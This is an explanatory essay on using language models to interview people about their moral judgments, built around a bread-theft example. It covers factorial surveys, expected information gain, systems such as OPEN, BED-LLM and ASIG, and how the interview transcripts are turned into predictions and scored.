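Models seem able to write competent cases. For *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), 39 people, mostly doctoral students in computer science and psychology, rated short moral scenarios from an established set and new ones by GPT-5-mini. They reacted similarly to the two sets overall. The established scenarios averaged 3.45 and the new ones 3.31, a difference within the range the researchers had defined in advance as negligible. This comparison didn't test the harder task of choosing the right case for one person, given what she has already said.

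### Philosophers, casuists and sociologists

Philosophers have long used imagined cases to test moral principles, a practice known as the method of cases. In "Killing, Letting Die, and the Trolley Problem" (1976), Judith Jarvis Thomson compared two cases. In the first, a driver can turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one. In the second, a man can save the five only by pushing someone off a footbridge into the trolley's path. She thought the driver may turn the trolley but the man may not push. Acting kills one person and saves five in both cases, so a principle that counts only deaths can't explain why her verdicts differ.

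Thomson wanted to know which principle was correct, whereas an interviewer wants to know what the respondent thinks. Awad and colleagues would call the interviewer's work descriptive rather than normative ethics. The interviewer therefore has to record an awkward verdict that a philosopher may dismiss as a prejudice, even if it is one.

Casuistry starts with cases on which people agree and reasons by analogy to disputed ones. Theft in need is among its oldest subjects. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas argued in the *Summa Theologiae* that a person in urgent need, with no other remedy, may take what belongs to someone else, and may do the same for a neighbour in similar need. Later casuists argued about how severe the need had to be. In 1679 Pope Innocent XI condemned the claim that people may steal in grave need, not only in extreme need. The cases of the missed lunch, the stranger's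 child and the food bank in the table above test the same conditions. An interviewer model can also work as the casuists did, starting with a verdict the respondent is sure of and asking how a harder case differs.

Sociologists developed a more systematic version, the factorial survey. Jasso (2006), in *Factorial Survey Methods for Studying Beliefs and Judgments*, sets out a framework for it based on the work of Peter Rossi. The researchers choose the features beforehand, combine them in short descriptions called vignettes, and ask people to rate each one. They can then estimate an equation for each respondent's judgements. A simple one for the bread example, with two features, would be:

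$$J = b_0 + b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2 + b_{12} x_1 x_2 + e$$

Here $J$ is how acceptable she finds the theft, $x_1$ is 1 if the child is starving and 0 if not, and $x_2$ is 1 if there is no other way to get food and 0 if there is. The starting point is $b_0$, the other $b$ terms are the weights she gives these facts, alone or combined, and $e$ is what the two facts leave unexplained. The respondent in the table rejects the theft if the child has only missed lunch or if the food bank is open. She accepts it only when the child is starving and there is no other way to get food, so her $b_1$ and $b_2$ would be small and her $b_{12}$ large.

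Estimating such weights takes many vignettes. *Access to Resources Shapes Maternal Decision Making* explains that two features with two versions each make four vignettes, but one feature with two versions combined with three features with four versions each makes 128. Researchers can show each person only a selection, but they then estimate some effects less accurately.

Many surveys go further and show each person only one version of a vignette. *Cooperative behavior in the workplace* varied three details of a story about drug misuse in a work team, making eight versions, and gave each respondent only one so that answers to one version wouldn't influence answers to another. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) likewise showed 132 people a single version of each of 20 dilemmas. These designs can show that a fact matters to a group on average, but not that it changed any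 one person's judgment. To show that, an interviewer has to give the same person both versions and accept that the person may notice the difference and try to be consistent.

A factorial survey also covers only the features its designers thought of. If the designers of a survey about theft had left out revenge, no amount of data would have revealed that it mattered.

### Where invented cases go wrong

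Models easily change too much at once, especially when researchers ask them to make a case difficult. *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning in language models, prompts a model to rewrite a scenario in 300 to 400 words to include conflicting loyalties, professional and legal risks, possible harm to others, time pressure and incomplete information. This suits a test of whether a model can notice and weigh many considerations, but in an interview, the respondent's verdict would reveal almost nothing about which of them she cared about.

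Respondents also fill in missing facts. In another of Li and colleagues' transcripts, GPT-4 asked whether it was ethical to steal a loaf if you could afford to buy it but the store was closed. The participant said no because you would be damaging the store, though GPT-4 hadn't mentioned any damage. The participant seems to have imagined a break-in, and might have answered differently if the door had been open or a delivery had been sitting outside. Without the explanation, a reader would naturally have taken the answer to mean that people who can pay should pay.

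Awad and colleagues dealt with this problem by asking people what they were assuming. Their participants judged reasons for cutting in line at a deli, an airport or a bathroom. They also estimated how long the person cutting would delay the line, how much that person would benefit and how much the others would suffer. An interviewer model can do the same for a single case by asking what the respondent pictured.

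The wording of a case also matters. GPT-4's bread cases were about what "you" might do. *Morality is Contextual* describes other people's actions, because judging what someone else did is a different task from deciding what to do yourself. A respondent might forgive a desperate father for stealing and still believe she would never steal. In Li and colleagues' study, GPT-4 asked whether a theft was "ethical", but participants in the final test judged whether it was "morally permissible". Some people think an act can be permissible without being ethical in any fuller sense, so their answers could differ because of the wording alone.

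Implausible cases cause other problems. *Social judgments at the intersection of class and gender across cultures* gives the example of an unemployed person with a high income. Respondents may ignore the facts that don't fit together, or focus on them to try to make sense of the story. In that study, the implausible vignettes neither wiped out nor greatly inflated the effects of the features involved. But those vignettes were merely odd, whereas Wu and colleagues' series can end with a choice about whether to use torture for a greater good, and people have no experience to check that verdict against. Awad and colleagues chose queues over runaway trolleys because everyone knows what it is like to wait in line.

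Models also repeat themselves. In the transcript with the closed store, GPT-4 asked about stealing to feed a starving child and later about stealing to feed a large group of people in need. The participant said yes both times. Someone who would steal for one child would probably steal for a crowd, so the second question took time from a five-minute interview and revealed very little. A question involving a food bank, a poor shopkeeper or a thief with a grudge would have been more useful.

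### When both options are bad

A case that allows only two answers can force people to choose something they would never choose in real life. For example, a respondent may have to say whether a father should steal a loaf or let his child starve, when she might have preferred him to ask the baker for it.

In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied what people do when they have more than two options. Their MoralAltDataset contains 307 dilemmas. A person faces the conflict in 156 of them, which are based on film plots, and an AI system does in the other 151. Each dilemma has its two original options, a compromise that keeps an important aim from each, and a "reframed" option that changes the conflict itself, for example by introducing another person or a new principle. In the bread case, the father might compromise by taking the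 loaf and leaving a promise to pay. Asking the other customers to buy it for him would be closer to a reframing.

Five people judged each dilemma, and the researchers took the most popular answer as the group's choice. The shares below are for dilemmas where people wrote the new options and for those where GPT-5 wrote them.

| Group's choice | New options written by people (164 dilemmas) | New options written by GPT-5 (143 dilemmas) |
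|---|---|---|
| Compromise | 34.8% | 37.8% |
| Reframed option | 25.6% | 24.5% |
| Either original option | 39.6% | 37.8% |

People chose compromise more often than any of the other three options, but in well under half of the dilemmas. If they had picked at random, they would have chosen each option about a quarter of the time, so the preference for compromise is real but moderate, and they chose the reframed options no more often than chance. In the film-based dilemmas about safety and security, people rarely chose either of the new options.

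The study had only 31 participants, and different people saw the two-option and four-option versions, so it can't show how many people would have changed their answer. Choi and colleagues also cite a larger experiment by Guzmán and colleagues (2022), in which 71% of 1,745 participants chose a compromise in at least one version of a dilemma about war. Together, the two studies make it risky to read a forced choice as a ranking of values. Someone who lets the father steal may care a great deal about the baker's property but have had no way to show it.

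The interviewer can address this by letting respondents propose another option, which is easy in a conversation. If a respondent says that the father should ask for the loaf, her answer shows that the baker's consent matters to her. The interviewer can then add that the baker has refused and ask again. Without this follow-up, she could avoid every hard choice by inventing a way out, and the interview would never reveal which value she puts first.

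The interviewer shouldn't rely on another model to test whether its options are reasonable. On average, the 15 language models in the study chose one of the new options in 41% of dilemmas when people had written those options and in 82% when GPT-5 had. People's choices hardly differed between the two groups. The two groups contained different dilemmas, so GPT-5's authorship may not fully explain the gap, but a compromise that models tend to choose may have no special appeal for people.

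### What one verdict can establish

A verdict eliminates every rule that would have led to the opposite answer, provided the respondent understood the case as the interviewer meant it and answered carefully. It doesn't distinguish between the rules that remain. *Visual encoding of social cues predicts sociomoral reasoning* gives the example of a person who decides not to steal. The reason might be fear of punishment or a belief in the right to property. To tell them apart, the interviewer could ask about a theft that nobody would ever discover.

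A matched pair reveals more than a single verdict because it shows that a particular fact made a difference, but it may not show why. Someone who lets the customer with the tap water skip the queue, but not the one with the soda, may think that paying customers should wait their turn. Or she may be considering what would happen if everyone did the same, which Awad and colleagues call universalization. Their example of a person who buys a bottle of water for an injured cyclist outside can help distinguish these reasons. If she lets that person skip the queue, she doesn't believe that paying customers must always wait.

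Asking for the reason directly is quicker, but people can't always give one. Psychologists call this moral dumbfounding. *Effects of Money on Utilitarian and Deontological Inclinations in Moral Judgments* describes it as a prominent example of moral judgements that can come from intuition rather than deliberate thought. Even a respondent who explains herself fluently may have thought of the explanation after she made up her mind.

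The interviewer can test the respondent's explanation by using it to predict her verdict on another case. If she accepts stealing the bread because a child's life matters more than a shop's property, she should also accept stealing medicine the child needs to survive. If she doesn't, the interviewer can ask what makes the medicine different.

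## How the most informative next question is chosen

Besides the medicine case, the interviewer could ask about a starving adult, a spiteful stranger or a thief who comes back to pay. A respondent can judge only a limited number of cases before she tires, so the interviewer needs a way to choose the next one.

### Asking the model to decide

The simplest method is to tell the model to ask the most informative question, as Li and colleagues did when they had GPT-4 invent their bread cases. This doesn't guarantee that the model will find that question, because it can write a sensible-looking one without listing the values the respondent might hold, working out how a person with each of those values would answer, or comparing the question with any alternative.

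*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the method of choosing questions matters in 20 Questions, a game where a player has up to 20 yes-or-no questions to identify something hidden, such as an animal. OpenAI's GPT-4o identified 45 of 100 animals when prompted to identify each one in as few questions as possible, and 62 when it also wrote out its reasoning before each question. It identified 70 when a program gave it a set of candidate questions and told it to pick the most informative, and 93 when the program instead calculated which candidate was most informative.

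GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may judge questions better. Still, the gap between 70 and 93 suggests that a model can fail to pick a good question even when one is available.

People can notice when a model interviewing them chooses its questions poorly. In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 asked people open-ended questions about which news articles they would like to read. One participant wrote that the chatbot missed much of what they had said, "as though it had its own 'agenda'". Another complained that it kept asking the same question in the same way.

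### Entropy and expected information gain

To calculate which question is best, a program needs a measure of uncertainty. The usual one is entropy. Suppose the respondent's values could be any of several possibilities, or hypotheses, and the program gives each hypothesis $\theta$ a probability $p(\theta)$. The entropy is:

$$H(\theta) = -\sum_{\theta} p(\theta)\,\log_2 p(\theta)$$

The unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certainty has an entropy of zero.

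After each answer, the program raises the probability of the hypotheses that predicted it and lowers the rest. It doesn't know the answer in advance, so it works out how much uncertainty each possible answer would leave and averages these amounts, giving likelier answers more weight. The expected information gain (EIG) of a question $x$ is the current uncertainty minus this average:

$$\text{EIG}(x) = H(\theta) - \sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\, H(\theta \mid y, x)$$

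Here $y$ is a possible answer. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed the measure in 1956 for choosing scientific experiments, and an interview question can be treated as an experiment whose result is the answer.

The same quantity has a second form, which is often easier to calculate:

$$\text{EIG}(x) = H(y \mid x) - \sum_{\theta} p(\theta)\, H(y \mid \theta, x)$$

The first term is the program's uncertainty about the answer. The second is how uncertain it would still be, on average, given the respondent's values. A good question therefore has an answer that is hard to predict now but would be easy to predict given those values. Choudhury and colleagues give the example of asking about someone's favourite ice cream to learn about their taste in films. The answer is hard to predict, but knowing their taste in films perfectly wouldn't make it any easier, so the EIG is zero.

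### Three possible rules about bread

Suppose the program considers three rules that a respondent might hold, with these probabilities:

- Theft is allowed when the thief is starving (1/2).
- Theft is allowed only when the thief is starving and the victim is a large company (1/4).
- Theft is never allowed (1/4).

The entropy is 1.5 bits. The program can now compare three cases.

| Case | Rules that allow the theft | Chance of a yes | Average uncertainty left | EIG | EIG if 10% of answers are wrong |
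|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A starving person robs a poor baker | First | 1/2 | 0.5 bits | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |
| A starving person robs a large company | First and second | 3/4 | 0.69 bits | 0.81 bits | 0.41 bits |
| A well-fed person robs a poor baker | None | 0 | 1.5 bits | 0 | 0 |

If the respondent excuses the person who robs the baker, only the first rule fits and no uncertainty remains. If she doesn't, the other two rules are equally likely, which leaves one bit of uncertainty. Each answer has a probability of one half, so the average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bits and the expected information gain (EIG) is 1 bit.

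A yes to the company case is more likely but less useful, because it is consistent with both the first and the second rule. The case of the well-fed thief is useless because all three rules forbid the theft.

An interviewer who starts with the baker (1 bit) identifies the rule after 1.5 questions on average, compared with 1.75 for one who starts with the company (0.81 bits).

The last column assumes that respondents misread a case or choose the wrong answer 10% of the time. Even someone who knew a respondent's rule would then have 0.47 bits of uncertainty about her answer. Subtracting this from the program's uncertainty about the answer, which is 1 bit for the baker question and 0.88 for the company question, leaves 0.53 and 0.41 bits. Errors make both questions about half as informative, but the baker question is still better.

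### When the real criterion is missing

Now suppose the respondent's real criterion is whether the thief pays for the bread later. Neither case mentions payment, so she assumes that the thief never pays and condemns the theft from the baker and then the theft from the company. If the program assumes that she makes no errors, it gives a probability of 1 to the rule that theft is never allowed, even though she doesn't hold that rule. The entropy is then zero, and so is the EIG of every further question.

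A case where the thief returns the next week with the money would reveal the mistake, but the program's scoring doesn't favor it. All three rules give the same verdict whether or not the thief pays, so adding repayment to a case never raises its score.

If the interviewer asks anyway whether a starving person may take a loaf from the poor baker and pay for it a week later, the respondent might say yes. Only the first rule allows this theft, but her earlier answer condemning the theft from the baker contradicts that rule. If the program assumes no errors, none of the three rules fits all of her answers, so it is at least clear that something is wrong. If the program allows for 10% errors, it treats her most revealing answer as a probable mistake, and the probability that she thinks theft is never allowed falls only from 88% to 75%.

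The calculation can only choose among the hypotheses on its list. It would find her real criterion only if somebody added a rule about repayment, perhaps after asking her why she condemned the theft. The quality of the questions therefore depends on who or what supplies the hypotheses.

### OPEN: weights on a fixed list of features

Handa and colleagues called their system OPEN, for Optimal Preference Elicitation with Natural language. It describes a person's preferences as a set of weights on features, such as whether an article discusses science. GPT-4 supplies the features and the wording, while an ordinary program does the calculations:

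1. GPT-4 reads a short description of the subject, lists ten features that may matter to people, and ranks them by importance.
2. The program draws many random sets of ten weights. Each set is a hypothesis about the person, which the paper calls a persona. The weights vary more for the features that GPT-4 ranked higher.
3. The program considers every possible comparison between two options with two features each, and selects the one with the highest EIG.
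4. GPT-4 turns this comparison into a plain question and writes an example for each option.
5. After the person chooses, the program gives more weight to the personas that predicted the choice and draws new ones that resemble them.

The probability of each answer comes from a standard formula for choices between pairs, the Bradley–Terry model:

$$p(a \text{ over } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_a - u_b)}}$$

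Here $u_a$ and $u_b$ are the total weights a persona gives to the features of options $a$ and $b$. If the totals are equal, the persona chooses at random. The further apart they are, the more predictable the choice is.

Handa and colleagues tested OPEN on people, with 39 to 48 in each condition. Participants answered questions for five minutes and then chose between two *New York Times* articles 15 times. The researchers scored each system by how much its predictions of these choices improved during the interview, with more credit for early improvement.

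The fairest test of how OPEN chooses questions compared its questions with two-option questions that GPT-4 wrote on its own from the same ten features. The same program made the predictions in both conditions, and its predictions were better with OPEN's questions.

When GPT-4 made the predictions from the transcripts, its own open-ended questions far outperformed OPEN's comparisons. OPEN as a whole still scored highest because its program made much better use of people's choices than GPT-4 did, but that program can't read free-form answers. The study therefore supports calculating which comparison to ask, and doesn't show whether comparisons work better than conversation.

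OPEN would also face two problems with the bread cases. Its list of features is fixed at the start of the interview, so if GPT-4 left out repayment, the program would never ask about it. It also adds up the weights, so it can't represent a respondent who thinks starvation excuses theft only when there is no other way to get food. The experiment largely avoided this second problem because it used news articles, and liking science and liking politics can add up. Preferences among news articles are also a matter of taste, so the experiment didn't test normative preferences.

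### BED-LLM: hypotheses in words

The system that found 93 animals is called BED-LLM, short for Bayesian experimental design with large language models. Its hypotheses are descriptions in ordinary language, and it can write new ones after every answer. In the game, each turn works as follows:

1. The model writes a varied batch of hypotheses, with a target of at least 15.
2. The model checks each hypothesis against all the earlier answers. The program discards any hypothesis under which one of those answers would have had a probability below 0.2, and treats the rest as equally likely.
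3. The model proposes 15 questions that would divide the remaining hypotheses into roughly equal groups.
4. For every combination of hypothesis and question, the program obtains the model's probability for each possible answer.
5. The program calculates the EIG of each question and asks the best one.

The check in the second step was essential. Even after one game had established that the hidden person was male, GPT-4o-mini still suggested Rosa Parks and Angela Davis. Without the check, GPT-4o's score on animals fell from 93 to 25.

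Models also tend to produce the same few hypotheses repeatedly. When Choudhury and colleagues asked a model 200 separate times to name a famous person who fitted the answers so far, it mostly gave a handful of names, such as Vincent van Gogh. A model listing possible views on theft might likewise offer 15 versions of the most common one and miss the unusual view a respondent holds. BED-LLM therefore asks for a batch of hypotheses at once and tells the model to vary them.

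The table gives GPT-4o's success rate on 100 hidden targets of each type.

| How the next question was chosen | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o wrote it directly | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| GPT-4o reasoned first, then wrote it | 62% | 63% | 49% |
| GPT-4o picked from BED-LLM's candidates | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| Program picked the most even split of the hypotheses | 83% | 63% | 40% |
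| Program picked the highest EIG (BED-LLM) | 93% | 86% | 64% |

The even-split method assumes that each hypothesis implies one definite answer. This is roughly true of animals but less so of the "things", which included professions, events and mythical creatures. Across the six models in the study, BED-LLM raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over direct prompting.

Language models gave all the answers in these games and also played the users in a second test, which was closer to an interview about preferences. OpenAI's o3 turned the film ratings of 200 real people into short descriptions of their tastes, and another model played each person and answered five multiple-choice questions. The questioner then recommended ten films, which the answering model rated from 1 to 5. BED-LLM's recommendations scored higher than those from direct prompting, but the improvement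 was smaller than in the games. The simulated users had no preferences beyond what their descriptions contained or implied, and they didn't get tired or change their minds.

BED-LLM has a better chance than OPEN of revealing that repayment matters, but only if the model generates a hypothesis about repayment. After the respondent has condemned both thefts, the model might generate the hypothesis that she excuses theft only if the thief pays later. That hypothesis fits both of her answers, so it would pass the check, and a case involving repayment would then have a high EIG.

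The extra calculation also takes time. With Qwen2.5-72B, a large open model, 100 animal games took about two and a half hours, compared with 26 minutes for direct prompting.

### Building the calculation into the model

*Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues, July 2026) introduces a method called Amortised Sequential Information Gathering (ASIG). It is meant to amortise this calculation, which means doing it once, during training, instead of repeating it in every conversation.

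During training, the model plays 20 Questions against a larger model that knows the hidden item. From each point in a game, the smaller model writes eight alternative continuations, which serve as the candidate questions. It also supplies the hypotheses and answer probabilities used to calculate expected information gain (EIG), much as in BED-LLM. Each continuation earns one reward for the EIG of its first question and another for identifying the item within three questions. Training makes the better continuations more likely. Afterwards, the model writes its next question directly, without listing hypotheses or calculating EIG.

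Hartmann and colleagues trained two small models, with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters, and tested them on 100 animals and 100 plants. They compared the trained models with the same models before training and with their own reimplementation of BED-LLM. The table shows the success rates.

| Model and category | Before training | ASIG | BED-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, animals | 7.6% | 21.0% | 19.2% |
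| 7 billion, plants | 6.8% | 16.6% | 22.8% |
| 14 billion, animals | 35.0% | 39.2% | 26.4% |
| 14 billion, plants | 11.8% | 13.6% | 21.0% |

ASIG was 25 to 36 times faster than BED-LLM and beat it on animals but not on plants. The gains for the larger model were small. Some of the improvement may have little to do with more informative questions. The models rarely guessed a specific item at first, so the researchers began by rewarding correct guesses alone and added the EIG reward later. After training, the smaller model guessed earlier in the game. The paper leaves separating the effects of the two rewards to future work.

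BED-LLM did much worse here than in the original study. Choudhury and colleagues reported that it raised the score of another small model, Llama-3.1-8B, from 8% to 63% on the same animals and never lowered a model's score. In the new study, it made the 14-billion-parameter model worse at identifying the animals. The two studies used different models and code, and Choudhury and colleagues also gave credit for the system's best guess after the final question. The benefit of calculating EIG depends on these details.

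Hartmann and colleagues tested whether the skill would carry over to another subject by having their models play doctors who question a patient before choosing a diagnosis or other clinical answer. A larger model played the patient. Accuracy rose from 46.7% to 47.6% for the smaller doctor model and from 54.1% to 54.2% for the larger doctor model. These small gains give little reason to expect that training on animals would help a model ask about values. No real people answered questions in any of these tests.

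A trained model would also be harder to check. With OPEN, researchers can see the program's estimate of how much weight a person gives to each feature. BED-LLM produces a list of hypotheses that anyone can inspect for a missing view. ASIG discards its list once training is over.

### People whose preferences move

These methods assume the respondent has settled preferences. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024), in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, simulated people who break this assumption. Their main example was a choice between two patients who need the same kidney. The patients differ in features such as how long they have waited and how many years of life they would gain. Most of the simulated people gave each feature a weight and chose the patient with the higher total.

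A program asked each simulated person up to 50 comparison questions and then predicted their answers to 1,000 new ones. It chose the questions either at random or by one of two kinds of active learning. The Bayesian method picked the comparison with the highest expected information gain (EIG), and a simpler method picked the one whose answer its current model predicted with the least certainty.

| Simulated difficulty | Active learning compared with random questions |
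|---|---|
| Errors in the answers, mostly in close choices | The Bayesian method did better even with large errors; the simpler method did better only with small ones |
| Weights that vary from one question to the next | About the same at almost every level of variation |
| A sudden switch to unrelated weights, with 5 features | The Bayesian method moved ahead within about 20 questions of the switch |
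| A sudden switch to unrelated weights, with 10 features | Both methods did about the same or worse |
| Features missing from the program's list | The advantage shrank as more features were missing |

The sudden switch in preferences hurts active learning so much because the method uses earlier answers to decide what to ask. After the switch, it keeps choosing questions that would have been informative about the old preferences. Random selection avoids this problem because it doesn't use earlier answers.

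The last row is the repayment problem again. When the simulated people used many features the program didn't know about, choosing questions carefully worked only slightly better than choosing them at random.

The simulations involved no real people, so they show which conditions would cause trouble but not how common those conditions are. In an earlier kidney study, participants departed from their usual choice 10% to 18% of the time on some repeated comparisons. But occasional slips are very different from adopting entirely new priorities halfway through an interview.

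Keswani and colleagues suggest giving recent answers more weight, or ignoring the first few, if researchers know in advance that early answers are unstable. Without that knowledge, an interviewer could include some cases chosen beforehand. Those cases would make the interview slightly less efficient, but they would still be useful if the program's model of the respondent were wrong.

### Questions people can answer reliably

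The question that is most informative in theory may be hard for people to answer. The simpler method in the simulations looks for close choices, which are where people are most likely to waver.

In the bread example, suppose respondents find the poor baker's case agonising and give an answer that doesn't match their rule 30% of the time, while the error rate for the large company's case stays at 10%. The EIG of the baker's case then falls to 0.12 bits, below the company's 0.41. The company's case becomes the better question once the error rate for the baker's case passes about 14%.

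This adjustment requires an estimate of how reliably people answer each case. BED-LLM uses the language model's uncertainty about what a person with certain values would say, which is different from the person's own uncertainty. The model may predict with near certainty that anyone who holds the first rule would excuse the theft from the baker, while a respondent who does hold it wavers.

Allowing for errors can make the program repeat a question. Suppose the respondent excuses the theft from the baker, and the program assumes that 10% of answers are wrong. Asking about the baker again now has an EIG of 0.21 bits, compared with 0.12 for the company case. The calculation treats the second answer as independent of the first, but a person who remembers her first answer will probably just repeat it. The repetition may also irritate her, as it did the participant who complained about the chatbot.

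Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, include the respondent's effort directly. They score a question by its EIG minus the cost of answering it:

$$U(x) = \text{EIG}(x) - c(x)$$

Kobalczyk and colleagues also explain why offering more answers can make a question more informative. If responses are perfectly reliable, a question with two possible answers provides at most one bit of information, and a question with four provides at most two. The most informative question would therefore list every hypothesis and ask which is correct. They reject this approach as unnatural and tiring, since people would have to examine every option.

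A further objection, when the questions are about values, is that this calculation favors the direct question that cases are meant to replace. In the bread example, the interviewer could resolve all 1.5 bits of uncertainty by reading out the three rules and asking the respondent which one she holds. But the woman who sincerely said that stealing is always wrong would have picked the third rule, and the case of the starving child would have shown that she was mistaken. Kobalczyk and colleagues acknowledge that people may answer incorrectly or say "I don't know", but they leave this out of their calculation for simplicity.

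BED-LLM uses multiple-choice questions because a model can give a meaningful probability to each of five letters, but not to every sentence a person might write. But respondents then can't answer in their own words, which is what made a conversation attractive. In the film test, the fifth option was always "none of the above", so respondents could at least signal that the list was incomplete. An interviewer could then ask what was missing and add the answer to the hypotheses.

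Wording matters as well. Handa and colleagues showed some participants OPEN's chosen comparisons as bare lists of present and absent features instead of as questions in plain English. The program selected the comparisons in the same way, but its predictions were significantly worse. One participant wrote of being "thoroughly confused" at first. After early trials, the researchers had also limited each option to two features because this gave the best balance between information and mental effort.

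The interviewer can skip some hard questions if it is clear about what it needs to know. Choudhury and colleagues make a similar point about computer code. They argue that a system should measure its uncertainty about what the code does, because if two programs do the same thing, it doesn't matter which one the user has in mind. Similarly, an assistant that will only deal with small shops doesn't need to know whether the respondent would excuse theft from a large company. It could measure its uncertainty about her verdicts on the cases it is likely to face, and ask only about differences between rules that would change those verdicts.

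## How answers become predictions, and how accurate they are

After the interview, a predictor uses the transcript to estimate how the respondent would judge cases she hasn't discussed. In the bread study, Li and colleagues used GPT-4 both to interview people and to make these predictions.

### From transcript to probability

The predictor's prompt begins with the statement that a user follows a particular ethical code, and that the responses below show when this user would think it ethical to steal a loaf of bread. The transcript comes next, followed by one held-out case. GPT-4 must then give the probability that the user would find this theft ethical, from 0 ("definitely not") to 1 ("definitely yes"). It must output only the number and make its best guess if it is uncertain.

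Suppose the transcript contains a respondent's verdicts on the father, the missed lunch and the food bank, and the new case is about a starving adult who takes a loaf from a baker with plenty. All her earlier cases involved a child, but GPT-4 might still output 0.8 because her reasons are about survival. It never has to write out a rule, so nobody can see how it arrived at this number.

Li and colleagues first asked GPT-4 for a plain yes or no, but in pilot experiments it tended to give the same answer for every test case. They then asked for probabilities, which also distinguish confident predictions from doubtful ones.

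### Scoring the predictions

The main score, p(correct), is the probability the predictor assigned to the answer the respondent chose. If the predictor assigns 0.8 to yes, it scores 0.8 when she answers yes and 0.2 when she answers no. A predictor that always assigns 0.5 to yes scores 0.5 whatever she answers.

This score is closely related to the objective that Li and colleagues want to minimise, the weighted sum of the respondent's effort, $C$, and the disagreement between her verdicts and the predictions, $A$. If a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, the disagreement on a single case $x$ is:

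$$|f(x) - \hat{f}(x)| = 1 - p(\text{correct})$$

Here $f(x)$ is her verdict and $\hat{f}(x)$ is the prediction, so every gain in p(correct) reduces the disagreement by the same amount.

The researchers didn't have to choose the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$, because they gave every method the same five minutes and compared only the predictions. This shows which method predicts best after five minutes, but not whether a longer interview would be worth the extra effort.

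The second score rewards methods that learn quickly. GPT-4 made its predictions again from the transcript as it stood after each minute, and the score is the area under the curve showing how far the average p(correct) had risen since the start. For example, if a five-minute interview raises p(correct) by 0.10 in the first minute and then adds nothing, the area is 0.45. If another reaches the same 0.10 by gaining 0.02 every minute, the area is 0.25. The time GPT-4 took to write its questions didn't count.

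The p(correct) score rewards overconfidence. Suppose that, given the predictor's information, there is a 70% chance that a respondent will say yes. If the predictor outputs 0.7, its average score will be 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.58. If it outputs 1, its average score will be 0.7. An interview could therefore raise the score just by making the predictor more confident in guesses it would have made anyway.

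Li and colleagues also calculated AUROC, which doesn't have this flaw. It measures the chance that the predictor gives a higher probability to a case with a yes answer than to one with a no. The overall pattern was similar, but the improvements were generally smaller and more variable. They suggest that GPT-4's probabilities weren't comparable from one question to the next. Some of the gain in p(correct) may also have come from GPT-4 being more confident.

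### The 2023 experiment

Li and colleagues recruited 388 English-speaking participants in the United States and gave each one of three subjects: news articles, email addresses or stealing bread. Of the 121 people in the bread group, 30 wrote a paragraph about their views, 30 judged edge cases, 30 answered yes-or-no questions and 31 answered open-ended questions. Everyone then judged held-out cases that the researchers had written.

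After each of the three kinds of interview about bread, GPT-4 made significantly better predictions than it had before seeing any answers. Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than written paragraphs on all three subjects, but the difference for bread was not statistically significant. With about 30 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real advantage, so this result doesn't show that the two methods are equally good.

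A predictor that has seen no answers is also fairly easy to beat. If GPT-4's initial predictions about theft were too strict, almost any participant's transcript would have provided evidence that people tend to excuse stealing to survive. Its predictions would then improve even if it used nothing specific to that participant. Giving the predictor somebody else's transcript would show how much of the improvement depended on the participant's own answers.

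Participants' answers differed enough that learning about each person could improve predictions. Across the three subjects, answers to a test question had an average entropy of 0.77 bits, about the same as for a question that splits people 77 to 23. But on a question like that, always predicting the majority answer would be right 77% of the time without interviewing anyone.

Participants could also reread their conversation while judging the held-out cases, which may have made their verdicts more consistent with it. The researchers told them to follow their intuition if it conflicted with the conversation, but could not check whether they did.

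The interviews had a clearer advantage in effort. Participants rated how mentally demanding their task was from 1 to 7. They generally found the interviews no harder than writing a paragraph, and often easier, especially when they only had to judge cases or answer yes or no. Since effort is part of the objective, an interview that predicts moral verdicts only as well as a paragraph would still be an improvement if it took less effort.

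Participants also rated how much the chatbot had raised issues they hadn't thought of before. The average ratings were higher for bread and email addresses than for articles, which Li and colleagues attribute to trickier edge cases in the first two subjects. A new issue can make a transcript more complete, but it can also mean that the respondent is forming her view during the interview. However, a comparison of the groups' final answers showed no sign of a shift.

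### What newer models have added

Interviews produced better results in a much larger study. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) describes how Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and built an AI agent from each interview. The agents then predicted their person's answers to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. They were 85% accurate, compared with about 70% for agents given only demographic facts about the person.

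The 85% is relative to how consistently people answer. Participants took the survey again two weeks later and didn't always give the same answers. If someone gave the same answer 80% of the time, an agent that scored 85% would match 68% of their answers.

Su and colleagues' hour-long interviews brought no such benefit. The table shows how accurately GPT-5 predicted people's answers to the dilemmas when given different parts of the interview. Most questions had three to five options, so the figures are lower than they would be for yes-or-no questions.

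| What the prediction used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 39.2% |
| Answers to the ten main questions | 39.5% |
| Those answers and the adaptive follow-ups | 40.0% |
| The interviewer's summary of the person | 38.8% |
| The other participants' most popular answer, with no model | 40.7% |

The results are precise enough to make an improvement of more than about three percentage points unlikely.

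To find out why the interviews didn't help, the researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 examine 453 wrong predictions alongside the transcripts. In 85% of them, it found nothing in the transcript that favored the participant's choice over the alternatives. GPT-5 had overlooked a relevant passage in 4%, failed to connect several passages in another 4%, and drawn the wrong conclusion from the right passage in 7%. In this last group, GPT-5 tended to expect people to follow rules and avoid conflict when they had been more pragmatic.

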